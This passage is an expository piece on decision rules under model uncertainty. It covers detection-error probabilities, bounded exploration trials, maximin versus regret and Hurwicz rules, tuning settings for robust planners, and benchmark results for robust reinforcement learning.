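½ × Pr(picks B when A is true) + ½ × Pr(picks A when B is true)

As QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability* explains, a value near 50% means that the data can hardly tell the models apart, so the fear is difficult to dismiss. A value near zero means that the worst case is easy to reject. For p = 0.8 against p = 0.3, the figures are

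| Trials of the project | Detection-error probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 10 | 4% |

After ten trials that look like p = 0.8, an agent that still plans for p = 0.3 is clearly too cautious.

There is a simple formula for a common case in economics, where the worst model shifts the average of a normally distributed shock by w standard deviations in every period. Over T periods,

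detection-error probability = Φ( −|w| × √T / 2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.245 gives an error probability of 45% after one quarter of a year and 3% after 235 quarters. If the shocks have permanent effects on US consumption, the same shift leaves its typical level about a quarter lower after 60 years. Small differences between models can therefore do a lot of damage before the data expose them, which is a reason not to dismiss a worst case just because it looks so much like the best guess.

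The test fails when the agent's caution prevents the collection of the data it needs. A planner that has followed the routine for ten years still has a detection-error probability of 50%. Wang and Si's policy for protecting transient value has the same weakness. It follows the best policy for the worst-case model, runs a statistical test on the incoming data, and switches to learning for a while if the data contradict the model, which keeps the transient value above a fixed limit. In the joint project, however, the policy for p = 0.3 is the routine, which produces no data about p, so the agent would try the project only after a false alarm.

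### Would a bounded trial pay?

If nobody has tested the worst model, the designer can work out what testing it would cost. Ten trials of the joint project lose at most

10 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1.0

on average if p is at least 0.3. If p is 0.8, they gain 4 while they last, and the project then yields 0.4 more than the routine in every period.

The loss of 1.0 is an average. Ten failures in a row would cost 4, and this happens about 3% of the time when p is 0.3. The trial can also mislead. Suppose the agent adopts the project permanently only after eight or more successes, the pass mark from the section that compared the designs. It then adopts a good project 68% of the time and a bad one 0.2% of the time. Over the trial and the next 100 periods, the average results compared with the routine are

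| Pass mark | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 successes | +31 | −1.0 |
| 6 successes | +43 | −1.5 |

If p is either 0.8 or 0.3, the trial with the higher pass mark is worth running when the probability of 0.8 is just over 3%. The lower pass mark falls short of 95% confidence, but it adds 12 to the possible gain and only 0.5 to the possible loss. A strict maximin planner would refuse both versions, so the trial happens only if the designer allows a budget for exploration.

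Limiting the number of trials doesn't always limit the loss. In the trap bandit, ten pulls of the dangerous arm would cause no catastrophe about 90% of the time, so a trial without one would be weak evidence of safety, and the trial could still lose 1,000. Harm that appears late causes a similar problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites asbestos as a case where proof of the link to lung disease came too late to prevent severe damage. In a short trial, asbestos would have seemed cheap and useful. A designer who can't say when the harm would become visible can't use this calculation.

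### Partners an agent can watch

When the danger comes from another agent, it also matters whether the first agent can tell what its partner did and whether it can respond usefully. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with visible moves, it can do both. Tit-for-tat risks only a single point there, so permanent defection is needlessly cautious in a long game.

An agent that can't see its partner's moves can sometimes infer them from results. Suppose the joint project succeeds 80% of the time if the partner does its share of the work and 30% of the time if it doesn't. One failure is weak evidence that the partner is idle. But this is the statistical problem from the table of detection errors, so after ten periods the agent would misjudge its partner about 4% of the time. If the partner is idle, the agent loses 1.0 on average while finding out. It can then go back to the routine, which ends the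 loss and may also deprive the partner of its share of the gains.

A partner's good behaviour is poor evidence of how it will act later if it knows when the stakes will rise. Suppose one later period counts 100 times as much as the others. A partner could work hard for ten periods and then abandon the project in that one. An agent that trusted it would miss the 40 that the routine would have yielded, and could do nothing in later periods to make the partner regret it. Observing others also helps little when retaliation is self-defeating. A government can see that other countries have not cut their emissions, but raising its own in response would add to the damage it wants to prevent.

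### Softer rules on one table

A designer who decides that maximin is too cautious has other rules to choose from. Suppose the joint project also comes in a double-sized version, and that p is 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9:

| Option | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | Worst case | Largest regret | Hurwicz score (t = 0.7) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
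| Project | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Double project | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.395 | 0.65 |

Maximin selects the routine, the highest equally weighted average selects the double project, and minimising the largest regret selects the ordinary project. The regret rule accounts for missed gains, but its choices can depend on options that the agent doesn't take. If the routine were removed from the table, the largest regret would be 0.30 for the ordinary project and 0.25 for the double project, so the rule would switch to the double project.

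In 1951 Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a mix of its worst and best cases:

t × (worst case) + (1 − t) × (best case)

At t = 1 this is maximin. In the table, the agent chooses the routine if t is above 0.83, the project if t is between 0.55 and 0.83, and the double project if t is below 0.55.

Kosoy has shown that maximin with a different set of models gives the same choice. The construction takes the model that is best for the option Hurwicz's rule chooses, which here is p = 0.9, and mixes it into every model in the set with weight 1 − t. At t = 0.7, the project's lowest chance of success rises to

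0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48

and its new worst case equals its Hurwicz score. No other option's new worst case can exceed its own Hurwicz score, because the model mixed in is not necessarily the best one for that option. Maximin therefore picks the project. Finding the right model to mix in requires knowing the Hurwicz choice already, so the construction doesn't save any work. But it does mean that a complaint about maximin's pessimism can always become a complaint about the set. An agent that uses maximin with a lower limit of 0.48 behaves here just like a milder agent with a lower limit of 0.3.

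A related rule keeps the minimum but makes unlikely models count for less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes it under the name of variational preferences:

V(f) = min over P of ( E_P[ u(f) ] + c(P) )

The penalty c(P) limits how much models far from the best guess can influence the agent's choice. Maximin is the special case where the penalty is zero for models inside the set and infinite for those outside it. If p = 0.6 is the best guess and the other two models carry equal penalties, the agent switches from the routine to the project once the penalty exceeds 0.1, and to the double project once it exceeds 0.55.

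The last rule maximises the average subject to a limit on the worst case. With a floor of 0.3, the agent chooses the project. With a floor of 0.4, only the routine qualifies. With a floor between these, the agent can mix the two. A floor of 0.39 lets it join the project in one period out of ten, so it can collect ten trials in about 100 periods. Giving up 0.01 of guaranteed reward is enough to end the lock-in, provided someone uses the records. Safe reinforcement learning similarly maximises reward while keeping expected cost within a limit. This rule is the easiest of them to explain to the people who bear the risk, since they can set the floor themselves.

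The choice of rule can matter even to people who agree that they want to be cautious. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a dying lake that iron acetate might save, although the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. There are three scientific opinions:

| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
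| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints the first entry as 5, but its regret values are correct only if the entry is −5.) Maximin recommends doing nothing, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. The largest regret is 7 for doing nothing and 5 for treatment, so minimax regret recommends treatment. Hurwicz's rule doesn't recommend treatment for any value of t, because the best and worst cases are both 5 points higher for doing nothing.

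### Settings that control caution

Each design has at least one number that controls how cautious it is. The table gives the value at which the verdict changes in the joint project, under the set-ups from earlier sections.

| Setting | More cautious if | Joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the uncertainty set | Larger | With an estimate of 0.6, the planner joins if the radius is below 0.2 |
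| Prior weight on "anything can happen" | Larger | Over 120 rounds, the infra-Bayesian agent joins if the weight is below 0.9 |
| N, the records SPIBB requires | Larger | After ten trials, it joins if N is 10 or less |
| δ, the accepted risk of error | Smaller | After ten trials averaging 0.8, the safe learner joins if δ is above 4.1% |
| q, the fraction a quantilizer samples from | Larger | With a loophole that costs 2, it beats the routine if q is above 0.07 |
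| β, the share of belief covered by Cohen and Hutter's agent | Larger | With four models, it joins without asking if β is below 0.9 |

A small change in the confidence level can change the safe learner's decision. The learner joins the project at 95% confidence and keeps the routine at 96%, although nothing about the project has changed.

Designers usually derive the radius from a confidence level, so it shrinks as data accumulate. *Robustness and Ambiguity in Continuous Time* (2011) instead uses statistical detection theory to decide how much aversion to ambiguity is reasonable. For example, a designer might include only models that a statistician would confuse with the best guess at least 10% of the time. If the models differ only in the mean of a normal shock, the largest permitted shift after T observations is 2.56/√T standard deviations, so four times as much data halves it.

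Sometimes the radius is so small that robust planning isn't worth the trouble. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that some policy that is optimal for the estimated model falls short of the best worst-case average by at most

σ × H₀

where σ is the radius and H₀ is a constant for the problem. If H₀ is 10 and the designer can tolerate a loss of 0.05 a step, ordinary planning is good enough for any radius up to 0.005. Above that, it may still be good enough, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

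The other settings depend more on judgement. Users tune SPIBB's N by experiment. To choose q, a designer must estimate the harm that the base distribution does, and to choose β, the prior probability of a doomsday model. Both are hard to estimate. The weight on "anything can happen" is the least tied to evidence, because no observation can refute that hypothesis, but a designer can at least choose it by working backwards from the length of the task.

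None of these numbers means the same thing in every problem. QuantEcon shows this with two models of US consumption that differ in whether shocks fade. A detection-error probability of 5% corresponds to a risk-aversion setting of about 44 in the first model and 215 in the second. An engineer moving from the first model to the second could preserve the amount of doubt by keeping the 5% and recalculating the setting. Reusing 44 would unintentionally make the agent much less cautious.

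### What caution costs in practice

Recent measurements suggest that robustness can require little sacrifice in performance under the estimated model. *Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares robust and ordinary controllers on ten random problems with two dimensions and two time steps, using uncertainty sets with radii from 0 to 10. The robust controller had far lower worst-case costs, especially for large sets, and its cost under the estimated model was hardly higher. These problems are small, and they let a controller adjust its response by degrees. In the joint project, no such adjustment would improve the robust planner's worst case, so the planner gives up half of what it could have earned.

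Ignoring the worst case can also be expensive. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the worst-case averages of ordinary and robust planners in three test models:

| Model | Ordinary planner | Robust planner |
|---|---|---|
| I | −2 | 0 |
| II | −1 | −0.075 |
| III | 0.1 | 0.4 |

In models I and III, the ordinary planner chose the risky option however long it computed, because more computation only brought it closer to the best plan for the wrong model. The figures measure how much robustness helps in the worst case, but not how much it hurts when the estimated model is right.

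The evidence from learned robot controllers is more mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that agents trained against an adversary move more conservatively. In walking tasks they keep their centre of gravity low, and policies trained this way in simulation have transferred to physical robots more reliably than standard ones.

The broadest comparison, *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), collects 17 robust learning methods and reports tests under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including faulty observations, altered physics and delays. The robust methods did better than standard ones on average, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. Methods that learn by acting gained more from robust training than methods that learn from a fixed log. A method designed for one disturbance, such as altered physics, did not reliably do better under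 that disturbance than under others, so an engineer has to test it under the disturbances the robot is likely to meet.
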